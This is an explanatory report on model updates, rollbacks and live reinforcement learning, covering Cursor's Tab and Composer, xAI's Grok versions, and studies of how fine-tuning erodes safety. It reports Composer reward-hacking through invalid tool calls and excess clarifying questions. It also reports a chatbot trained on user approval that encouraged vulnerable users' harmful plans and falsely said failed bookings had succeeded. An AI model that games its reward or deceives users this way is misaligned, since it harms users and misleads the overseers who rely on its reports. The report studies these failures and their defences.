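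The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. After one update, accuracy on the online comments fell by 9.6 percentage points with the simplest prompt but rose with a prompt that included examples. An update could therefore make a developer's chosen prompt perform worse than one they had rejected.

On GitHub, 90% of the lost answers were toxic discussions that the older model had caught, though toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the set. Ma and colleagues recommend testing groups of similar cases, such as insults about someone's code, and raising an alarm when a group's accuracy falls by more than a set amount. Testing single answers would raise constant alarms, and an overall average could hide a fall in one group.

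Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, used software to help find such groups in six commercial updates and identified 63 where performance had got worse. Between 2020 and 2022, Google's image-tagging service improved overall but became 17.7 points less accurate at tagging people in black-and-white pictures, which could matter a lot to a newspaper searching its archive. A 2022 update to GPT-3 raised its average score on a set of questions, improving 21.2% of its answers but making 14% worse.

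More recent models show the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares Qwen2.5 with its successor, Qwen3, on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 correctly. Qwen3 got 365 of those (29.3%) wrong, but it correctly answered about 428 that Qwen2.5 had missed, so accuracy rose by 2.1 points. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, because the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning and got fewer than half the questions right. On school mathematics, where they could write out their reasoning, Qwen3 lost only 2.6% of Qwen2.5's correct answers.

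If a company could predict which requests the old model would get right and the updated one would get wrong, it could send those requests to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests. In their best case, a set of programming problems, this recovered 29.4% of the answers lost in the update and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. But that set contained only 17 lost answers, and no single warning sign worked for every task and update. Sending requests to the old model can also lower accuracy, because it gets some of them wrong when the new one would have been right.

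### Training a compatible successor

Developers can also train the new model to keep more of the old one's correct answers. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from Apple that gives a new model extra training on the task it will perform. During this training, the model learns to match the new version's original probabilities when it predicts the next token correctly, and the old version's probabilities when it doesn't.

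One test of MUSCLE used an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 and had the model pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. Without MUSCLE, 10.3% of all questions were answered correctly before the update and incorrectly after it. MUSCLE lowered that share to 6.1%, a reduction of about 40%. Accuracy also rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, so part of the reduction may come from the model making fewer mistakes overall.

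MUSCLE works less well when the old model is much weaker. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of a set of maths problems, and in the update to Phi 1.5, MUSCLE reduced regressions by just 2% and lowered the new model's accuracy by three points. It could also pass on the old model's biases, a risk Echterhoff and colleagues did not test. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a related problem in image recognition, where protecting the categories an old model knew can make it harder for the new model to learn others.

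An update meant for one subject can change answers in many others. When Usama and Qadir trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 medical questions, 22.1% of its answers to medical questions changed, as did 9.9% of its answers on other subjects. On those other subjects, 7.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy rose by only 1.1 points because the switches mostly cancelled out.

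In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to file science and technology news under business. Business was always option C, so the model partly learned to prefer C. It began choosing C in unrelated quizzes, and 21.8% of its answers outside news classification changed. When they shuffled the options during training, the figure fell to 7.9%.

To reduce these side effects further, the researchers "anchored" the new model to the old one. During training, they minimised

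$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta \times \text{average } \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \parallel p_{\text{new}})$$

The first term measures mistakes on the new task. KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old model's on a separate set of prompts, and *β* sets how heavily the training penalises that difference. With *β* at 10, the medical update changed only 1.4% of answers to unrelated questions, and the news update changed 1.1%.

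Anchoring reduced the benefit of the medical update. On a larger set of medical questions, ordinary training raised accuracy by 2.8 points and anchored training by 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring also preserves the old model's mistakes on other subjects, because it trains the new model to match the old model's choices whether or not they are right.

These results come mostly from multiple-choice questions. In open-ended chat, processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's answers, and Usama and Qadir could not show that any update stayed within their limits.

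### How a rollback works

A rollback is quick only if the company has kept the old version ready. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes blue-green deployment, in which a company keeps two identical sets of servers. One serves users while engineers prepare the new version on the other. If the new version fails after users are switched to it, the company can send them back to the first set, provided it is still running the old version. For a popular chatbot, this could mean paying for nearly twice as many expensive chips.

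Without a spare set of servers, engineers have to roll back in batches. They stop sending new requests to one batch, wait for its current requests to finish, load the old weights and test the result before moving to the next. If a company can spare 5% of its servers at a time and each batch takes an hour, the rollback takes 20 hours. Larger batches would shorten the rollback but leave fewer servers to handle requests.

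The old weights may also be useless without the software and data that went with them. For example, a document search system may store each file as a list of numbers produced by one model, and a different model may not be able to use those numbers. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore recommends restoring the whole configuration. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a control system for companies' AI traffic that keeps the last working settings if new ones fail to load. The system also distinguishes between the settings an administrator has saved and those in force, which helps engineers confirm that a repair has taken effect.

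Long agent sessions make a rollback harder. If a coding agent has been running on the faulty version for six hours, the company can let it finish, restart the task, or have the old model take over. The old model would start with the plans and mistakes in the session's history. It would also have to process that history from the beginning, because a cache made with one set of weights doesn't work with another. A rollback also doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or making a purchase.

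Memories can also outlast the version that wrote them. A flattering model might save a note that a user has an excellent business plan, and after a rollback the restored model would read that note before giving financial advice. To find such notes, the company needs a record of which version wrote each one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends logging the versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy behind an agent's actions, and a company could label memories the same way.

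Developers can't recall open weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. A developer can publish a corrected version and ask hosting companies to switch, but can't make everyone do so. Researchers benefit, because they can still test an old version after its developer has replaced it.

A rollback can also bring back old safety problems. An update often contains both improvements and faults, and returning to the previous weights removes both. If OpenAI had withdrawn the October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant, for example, it would also have lost that version's better responses to users in distress. The danger is greater if the update fixed a jailbreak, because attackers may have learned about it from the announcement. Before rolling back, a company should run its newest safety tests on the old version. It can sometimes keep a safety fix by putting it in a separate filter,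 which can stay in place when the weights are rolled back.

### Consent to live testing

OpenAI's simulation used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. Live tests affect people more directly because they change the answers people receive.

The case for telling users about a test is that they bear some of the risk. People ask chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and a company runs a test partly because it isn't sure the new version is better. Users who know about the test can double-check important answers and report odd behaviour. Even a short test could upset users who are attached to an AI companion if the companion suddenly seems like someone else. Medical researchers normally ask for consent before trying a new treatment on someone, and some AI tests carry similar risks.

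The argument against telling users about a staged rollout is that it can spoil the comparison between versions. Users who know they have the new version may look for faults or rate it more generously because it is new. If a consent requirement led a company to skip the test, the company might release a fault the test would have caught to everyone at once.

How much consent a test needs should depend on what could go wrong. A shorter greeting hardly needs a warning, but a change to how a chatbot responds to suicidal users deserves more than a line in the terms of service. For riskier tests, a company could tell users of both the old and new versions that they are in a test, but not which version they have until afterwards. This would avoid most of the bias in their ratings. The company could also let people leave the test, but if vulnerable people were more likely to leave, it would learn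 less about how the update affects them.

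## Products that train on their users and ship new checkpoints within hours

Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, has used online reinforcement learning to train two models in the editor. Programmers' reactions to the current checkpoint supply the reward signal for the next one, which replaces it within hours. A live test normally ends with one decision to keep or drop the new version, but for these models the company makes that decision several times a day. Everyone who uses such a model is using an intermediate model state.

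### The reward behind Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab guesses what a programmer will do next. Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model can show a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Bad suggestions interrupt people, so the model should sometimes show nothing. One solution is a separate filter, like the one the programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 in GitHub Copilot, a rival to Cursor. It scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they built the choice of whether to show a suggestion into its reward.

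In the simple version they describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is above zero only when *p* is above 25%. Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while showing one with a 20% chance earns −0.05, so the model does better by showing the first and withholding the second. The company can change how readily the model shows suggestions by adjusting the two rewards. With rewards of 0.9 and −0.1, for example, the threshold would fall to 10%.

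The reward Cursor actually uses also depends on the size of a suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

### Why each training step needs a release

Nobody gives the model the value of *p*. It has to learn from experience which suggestions people accept, and Cursor uses a policy gradient method to teach it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here means the Tab model with its current weights. The model varies its choices, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The standard formula for the direction of the adjustment is

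$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

where *θ* is the weights, *J* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the programmer's code, *a* is the model's action and *r* is the reward. The symbol *π* stands for the probability the model gives that action. The last part of the formula is the change in weights that would make the action more likely. An accepted suggestion moves the weights in that direction, a rejected one moves them the opposite way with a third of the force, and the software averages over all the reactions it has.

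Training on user reactions requires many of them, because single reactions can mislead. If users accept a certain kind of suggestion 20% of the time, the model should learn to stop making it, but each acceptance rewards the suggestion three times as much as a rejection penalizes it. The average reward is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so it takes about 250 reactions before the average is reliably below zero.

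The software also needs reactions to suggestions from the same model it is about to adjust, which engineers call on-policy data. Suppose the current model suggests deleting an unused function in 2% of the cases where it could, and one training step raises that to 30%. Few of the reactions collected before the step are to deletions, and many are to suggestions the new model no longer makes. Engineers could compensate by counting each old reaction to a deletion 15 times, but then the result would depend on the reactions of a handful of programmers.

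Cursor has to deploy each new checkpoint and observe how people respond to it before it can compute the next training step. Jackson and colleagues reported that one round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The company therefore can't finish training before the public uses the model, whereas it could with a frozen model.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor did not give the original acceptance rate, so the table assumes 30%.

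| | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Rejected | 700 | 487 |

Whatever the original acceptance rate, the number of accepted suggestions rises by only about 1%, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. Nearly all of the improvement is a drop in unwanted suggestions. The engineers intended this, and it helps users concentrate, but it doesn't show that the suggested code got better.

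RLinf, a team that builds open training software, tried to reproduce the method. Its *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes training a small coding model on 3,000 examples. The team had no large group of live users, so it used another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate the completions from 0 to 10. The small model's average score on 1,000 test examples rose from 4.53 to 6.90, while a model from the same family with about 20 times as many parameters scored 6.55. The method evidently works on a model of this kind, but DeepSeek-V3.1 seems to have supplied both the reward and the final grade, so some of the gain may only reflect what it tends to rate highly. The team said it was putting the system into production to test it in real businesses.

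### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is an agent that does larger jobs than Tab, reading files, running commands and editing code across a whole project. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained how Cursor had extended live training to Composer.

Training on real users removes the gap between simulation and actual use. Companies mostly train coding agents in simulated projects, but software is much worse at imitating a programmer than a programmer's computer. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes distinguish a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in each.

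In each round, software in the editor records how people respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions, converts the responses into rewards and calculates new weights. It then tests the new checkpoint on a set of evaluations, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys it if they show no significant regression. A round takes about five hours. Cursor ships these checkpoints through Auto, the setting in which it chooses the model for the user.

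Composer 2's weights are hard to move because they take up about a terabyte. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, of the infrastructure company Fireworks, explained that one step of reinforcement learning changes only some of them. The companies can therefore send just the differences, which may be 20 times smaller, and a server pauses for perhaps 30 seconds while it swaps in the new version. They developed this system for simulated training, and Cassano said they also use it for the live loop.

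In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error, and did not say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. If they are relative, a 10% rate of dissatisfied messages would have fallen to about 9.7%. Small gains like that could add up over many rounds. But the first two measures are probably close to what the training rewarded, so they are weak evidence that the model improved in other ways. Cassano declined to describe the reward signal when the interviewer asked about it.

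The evaluations before each release are a more independent check, as long as the tests stay out of the training data. But Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that the company had accidentally trained another model, Grok 4.5, on an earlier copy of the Cursor codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor did not know how large the advantage was and left the score out of the announcement.

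Live training also gives engineers less information per request. In a simulation, they can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, but a real user sees only one. A failed live attempt also wastes a programmer's time, not just computing time. Dzhulgakov described the live loop as effectively running A/B tests on users. Cursor therefore uses live training only to refine a model that is already good. As Cassano pointed out, people won't use a bad model, so it would never get the feedback it needs to improve.

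### Two ways around the reward

Reward hacking means earning a high reward, or avoiding a low one, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues reported two cases in Composer's live training.

The first involved tool calls, such as opening a file. Cursor's engineers discarded training examples with invalid calls, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

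A hypothetical example shows how training could produce this. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain hard task 30% of the time. An honest attempt then earns −0.4 on average, so training makes honest attempts less likely. A broken call earns no penalty because the example never reaches the training software. Since the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely as honest attempts become less likely. The engineers called the broken calls deliberate, but training could produce them without any intention on the model's part. The engineers fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

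The second case was harder to recognise as a fault, because asking a clarifying question is often right when a vague request could lead an agent to rewrite the wrong file. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a question when an edit looked risky. Nothing in the reward eventually made another question score worse than an edit, so the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor's engineers saw this in monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

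Both faults have the same structure as Tab's silence. Tab's designers deliberately gave the option of doing nothing a reward of zero, so that the model would hold back when unsure. Composer had two such options that its designers hadn't intended.

Jackson and colleagues did not explain how they found the broken calls, though engineers can easily count commands that the software rejects. The questions could have gone unnoticed for longer, because each one might seem reasonable to the person who received it, and only someone with data on all users could see the pattern.

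### How far real users prevent cheating

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because a flaw anywhere between the editor and the reward calculation can become a loophole. But they argue that the model will find it harder to get away with cheating. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when the model doesn't do the work they need, and their complaints can alert Cursor to the hack.

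Experience with simulated training partly supports this argument. For Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from real codebases, had the model rebuild them, and checked the results with automatic tests. Cursor reported that this led to unexpected reward hacking as the model became more skilled. A programmer who asked for a working feature would be harder to satisfy than a fixed set of tests. The argument also fits programming better than most subjects, because people usually run the code and find out whether it works.

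But the argument depends on a condition. The engineers write that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", and in both of Composer's hacks it didn't. A user whose task ended in a broken command was presumably annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance didn't affect training. The engineers had to discover the problem and change the reward before users' reactions could correct it.

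Some faults never annoy the user. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but stores passwords without encrypting them. The programmer sees that it works and keeps the code. Cursor would count that edit as a success, and if someone steals the passwords a year later, that feedback comes about 1,750 checkpoints too late. Jackson and colleagues wrote that Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the training favours whatever still looks right after an hour. They expect agents to take on longer tasks and get feedback less often, on complete results. That would help with faults that show up by the end of a task, but not with those that surface long afterwards, like the unencrypted passwords.

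People can also prefer an answer that is bad for them, as they did when thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. xAI's Grok 4.1 may be another example. From November 1 to 14, 2025, xAI compared it with the previous version on live traffic. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Hails Major Leap Forward With Grok 4.1 Update* calls this a "silent rollout". Grok 4.1 won 64.78% of the blind comparisons.

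Five months later xAI published results from an automated audit, in which one program puts a model under pressure in invented scenarios. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives these rates of bad behaviour, among others:

| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with misuse in chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Validated a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |

The version that users preferred in November did worse than Grok 4 on both measures. This doesn't prove that their preferences caused the decline. As far as is known, the comparison was a test rather than a source of training data, and xAI did not publish the number of scenarios. But the decline was not apparent from the votes. Users judging replies to their own questions can't see how the model would answer a stranger who wanted help with a fraud, and a person with a delusion may be glad to have it confirmed. The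 next section describes several laboratory studies that trained models on user approval.

Dissatisfied users may also leave. A programmer who gives up on Composer stops sending feedback, so later checkpoints learn from the users who stayed.

Users may deliberately try to make a model worse. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, promising that it would get smarter as people talked to it. Within a day users had it posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline, blaming a coordinated attack. Tay showed how quickly a hostile group can exploit a system that learns in public. It is a poor guide to how today's models learn, though, because some of its worst posts only repeated what people had told it to say, and Microsoft never published a full account of how it worked.

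### Reports of weekly updates to Grok 4.20

Grok 4.20 is a less certain case of a general chatbot that learns while in use. xAI launched it as a public beta on February 17, 2026. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a shop's blog, describes a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates the model every week from real-world use, without any action by users. A second beta followed on March 3. According to LatestLY, it followed instructions better, hallucinated less, and handled scientific notation and images better.

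Improvements like these could come from new weights, but some could also come from a different system prompt or better search software. xAI's system card of April 7 describes an ordinary sequence of training, with reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", and doesn't mention weekly updates or a rapid learning architecture, so it doesn't settle the question. Unless otherwise stated, its results are for "the final deployed checkpoint", which suggests that xAI had stopped changing the weights by then, at least for that version.

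Even if it had, people had already been using Grok 4.20 for seven weeks. The card doesn't give separate results for the two betas, so the 2% rate for validating delusions may not apply to the model people used in February. The outside organisations that tested the model's refusals received an early snapshot, not the final one.

Developers had a more stable product. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026), which tracks changes to xAI's documentation, lists API versions such as grok-4.20-0309-reasoning. If "0309" stands for March 9, xAI made that snapshot six days after the second beta. That would fit frequent weight updates, but one date isn't enough to establish a weekly schedule.

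xAI came closer to describing continual learning in a document about a later model. European law requires companies to publish a summary of the data they train on. In xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated July 8, the company reported that it had collected the data no later than June and that the model is "also continuously refined on new data after this date". It also confirmed that it trains on users' conversations, subject to their privacy settings.

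If "refined" means further training, the weights of Grok 4.5 could change after release. But xAI did not explain how often this happens, whether users' reactions supply the reward or whether the refined weights reach people under the same name. The phrase may only refer to the next numbered version. An updated edition from August 12, SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), repeats it and describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5. (xAI had by then changed its name to SpaceXAI.)

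People on social media sometimes claim that a lab is serving them checkpoints from an unfinished training run. These claims are guesses unless the company confirms them. Cursor has confirmed that it does this. xAI has confirmed only that it tested Grok 4.1 on live traffic before announcing it.

### Cursor as part of SpaceX

Cursor and SpaceXAI began working together on training in April 2026. SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, according to Cursor (2026). Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, gives the price as $60 billion.

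By then, Cursor's users were already helping to train Grok. Axios' *Scoop* reported that SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in July as a model for coding and office work rather than mainly a chatbot. SpaceXAI and Cursor had trained it on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including exchanges between developers and coding agents. For Grok 4.6 in August, SpaceXAI again used what it described as anonymised data on how people work in Cursor.

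This is slower than Composer's loop, because users' data affects only the next numbered release. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* described reinforcement learning on a wide range of prepared tasks and did not mention training on live reactions. Cursor has since released Grok 4.7, which it trained for longer on problems that take many hours. Such long tasks fit badly into a five-hour loop, because a user may not have judged the result before the next checkpoint is due. Cassano had expected this and said Cursor would eventually have to lengthen its rounds.

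Using one product's data to train another also raises a question of consent. The Information reported in *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* that engineers at Cursor found a potential problem shortly before SpaceX's AI unit introduced a personal agent, Grok Bot, in August. A programmer who agreed to help improve Cursor's suggestions might not have expected to help train another company's general model.

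When Cursor launched Grok 4.5, it promised to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of that size. It did not say whether Composer still received a new checkpoint every few hours. In March, it had been exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, each trained on that organisation's work. Two companies could then have different models under the same name, and each model would have fewer users to notice a fault. On November 30, Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that Cursor had become Grok Build and kept its agent harness, the software that connects a model to a programmer's files and tools.

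## Experiments on what further training does to alignment

Nobody outside Cursor or xAI can measure how each new checkpoint affects a model's safety. In a laboratory, researchers can run a safety test on an aligned model (one trained to behave as its developer intends), train the model further, and repeat the test. Because they control the further training, they know what changed between the two tests.

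### How harmless data can weaken a safeguard

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights. When training on a new task adjusts them, the network can become much worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Nobody has to train the model to do the old task badly. It is enough to leave the old task out of the new data. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises

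$$L = -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid u_i)$$

where *u* is a request in the training data and *a* is the desired answer. If every request is a school maths problem, nothing in this sum depends on how the model answers a request for help with a bomb. Training can therefore move the weights behind that refusal without any penalty. The same goes for a habit of admitting uncertainty or correcting a user's false belief.

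Training on harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse requests. A typical instruction dataset pairs every request with a helpful answer, so the model trains on thousands of examples of complying and none of refusing.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) first clearly showed that customers with no bad intentions could weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. After GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained for one pass on a popular set of ordinary instructions, 31.8% of its answers to harmful requests received the highest harmfulness rating, up from 5.5%. Later researchers have tried to prevent this loss, identify which examples cause it, and track it over several rounds of training.

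### Methods that protect old behaviour

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods from earlier research on forgetting could protect refusals. They started with LLaMA2-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and made it safe by training it on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They then trained this model on 5,000 maths problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 programming exercises.

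Afterwards they sent it harmful requests from three standard collections, and another model judged the replies. Without protection, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer) was 66.0% after the maths training, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after film reviews.

Replay mixes some of the old safety examples into the new training. A version called DER also stores the scores that the safe model gave each possible token, and minimises

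$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \times \text{average } \lVert z(x) - z_{\text{safe}}(x) \rVert^2$$

where *z* is the current model's list of scores for a stored example *x*, and *λ* sets how strongly training penalises a departure from the old scores. For the maths task, the researchers stored 250 safety examples, or 5% of the number of maths problems.

A related method, A-GEM, checks each training step against the gradients of stored examples. An example's gradient gives the direction and size of the change in weights used to learn it. If a step towards the new task would make the stored refusals less likely, A-GEM removes the conflicting part of the step.

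Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, instead penalises movement of the weights that matter most to safety:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}}\right)^2$$

Here *θ* is a weight and *F* estimates its importance from how sensitive the model's performance on the safety data is to it. If one weight has an *F* 100 times larger than another, moving it the same distance incurs a penalty 100 times as large.

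Two other methods don't replay safety examples. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal response to each new example close to the safe model's response. MagMax lets training run normally, then merges the changes from safety training and task training, keeping the larger of the two for each weight.

| Method | Attack success after maths | Maths problems solved | Attack success after programming | Programs that worked |
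|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER (replay) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM (checked steps) | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| LwF (internal responses) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax (merging) | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| EWC (weight penalty) | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

The two methods that kept a store of safety examples did best, and they only slightly reduced how well the model learned new skills. DER's loss of 2.8 points in maths could be due to chance, since the test had only 500 questions. EWC did not prevent most of the safety loss during the maths training, and it stopped the model from learning much programming.

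Another drawback of replay is that it can make a model refuse more harmless prompts. When the researchers made 10% of the maths training data harmful, DER held the attack success rate to 2.3%, compared with 76.7% without protection. But the model trained with DER also refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, while the unprotected model refused 1.3%. LwF refused only 3.0% of these prompts, with about the same attack success rate as DER. When 20% of the data was harmful, however, LwF's attack success rate jumped to 55.6%, while DER's was still only 3.5%. This difference matters to a company that trains on data from live users, because some of those users may be hostile.

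These results are encouraging for developers, who have plenty of their own safety examples to replay. But the tests measured much the same behaviour as the stored examples taught, which was refusing openly harmful requests. They don't show that replay preserves behaviour the stored examples don't cover. For example, a company that doesn't test for flattery might not store examples of candour either.

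### Which examples do the damage

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for a method that needs no safety data. They measured the size of each training example's gradient,

$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta L(x_i, y_i) \rVert$$

which shows how strongly the example pulls on the weights. They suspected that the strongest pulls came from examples that undo what safety training had changed.

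To check, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, choosing the examples in different ways. The attack success rate rose from 2.1% in the original model to 5.8% after training on examples with middling gradients, 12.7% on a random selection and 18.4% on those with the largest gradients. All the data was harmless and the amount was the same, so the differences came from which examples were chosen.

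The examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, and many asked the model to classify something or answer a closed question. An aligned chatbot tends to answer at length, so training it to reply with one word requires a large update. The damage seems to come from the form of the answer and to have little to do with its subject.

In the main experiment, three models learned four tasks in a row: general instructions, school maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The method dropped examples from each batch that were unusually easy or hard for the model, then kept the remaining examples with gradients closest to the median, about a fifth of the batch. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the stages of training and three repeats.

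| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Middling gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

O-LoRA, the closest competing method, makes each task change the weights in directions that earlier tasks didn't use. Limiting the size of every training step barely helped, and gave 31.2% at best on Qwen2.5. This supports the idea that some examples are worse than others whatever the step size.

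Selecting examples made training take about 1.5 times as long. It didn't reduce the two Qwen models' average performance on the new tasks, and it barely changed LLaMA's. LLaMA still gave unsafe answers to almost one in five harmful requests, and its results varied widely between stages. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safer, with attack success of 3.0% to 13.3%, but the models then scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the tasks.

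Bach and colleagues also measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Qwen2.5 scored 38.2% after ordinary training and 42.5% after training on the selected examples. Training on harmless data can apparently reduce accuracy as well as refusals. TruthfulQA doesn't measure whether a model would deceive someone to get what it was trained to seek.

The two studies of protective methods disagree in places. EWC more than halved the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5 but hardly helped LLaMA-3.1. On a second set of attacks, the success rate against LLaMA-3.1 was slightly higher with EWC (31.0%) than without it (27.8%), though that difference is within the variation between runs.

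If training on short answers does the most damage, the film-review labels in Alssum and colleagues' experiment should have been the most dangerous task, but they were the least dangerous. A model trained only on labels may answer a harmful request with "negative", which a judge would count as safe. The starting models also differed, since Alssum and colleagues did their model's safety training themselves, while Bach and colleagues used finished chatbots with established behavior.

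### Training on users' approval

Training on users' approval can reward unsafe behaviour directly, whereas forgetting reduces safety because the new training leaves it out. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this direct effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot that had already received safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they trained the chatbot on the conversations that had drawn the best and worst reactions, then collected new conversations with the updated version. Live products that learn from users follow the same cycle.

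Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When users wanted approval for taking drugs or stealing, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another setting, users asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

Every user in these runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for something like therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy conversations with a mixed population. Most users now preferred sound advice, and as few as 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful plans. The chatbot learned to identify those users and encourage their plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

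A simplified calculation shows why such a small group was enough. Suppose a user scores a reply 1 if they like it and 0 otherwise.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.02 |
| Encouragement only for the 2% | 1.00 |

A chatbot earns the most reward if it can tell the groups apart. Each simulated user came with a short description, which in the vulnerable group hinted that the person was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint, so other differences between the groups were enough to distinguish them. A real chatbot could find similar clues in a long conversation or in saved memories.

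The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove bad conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

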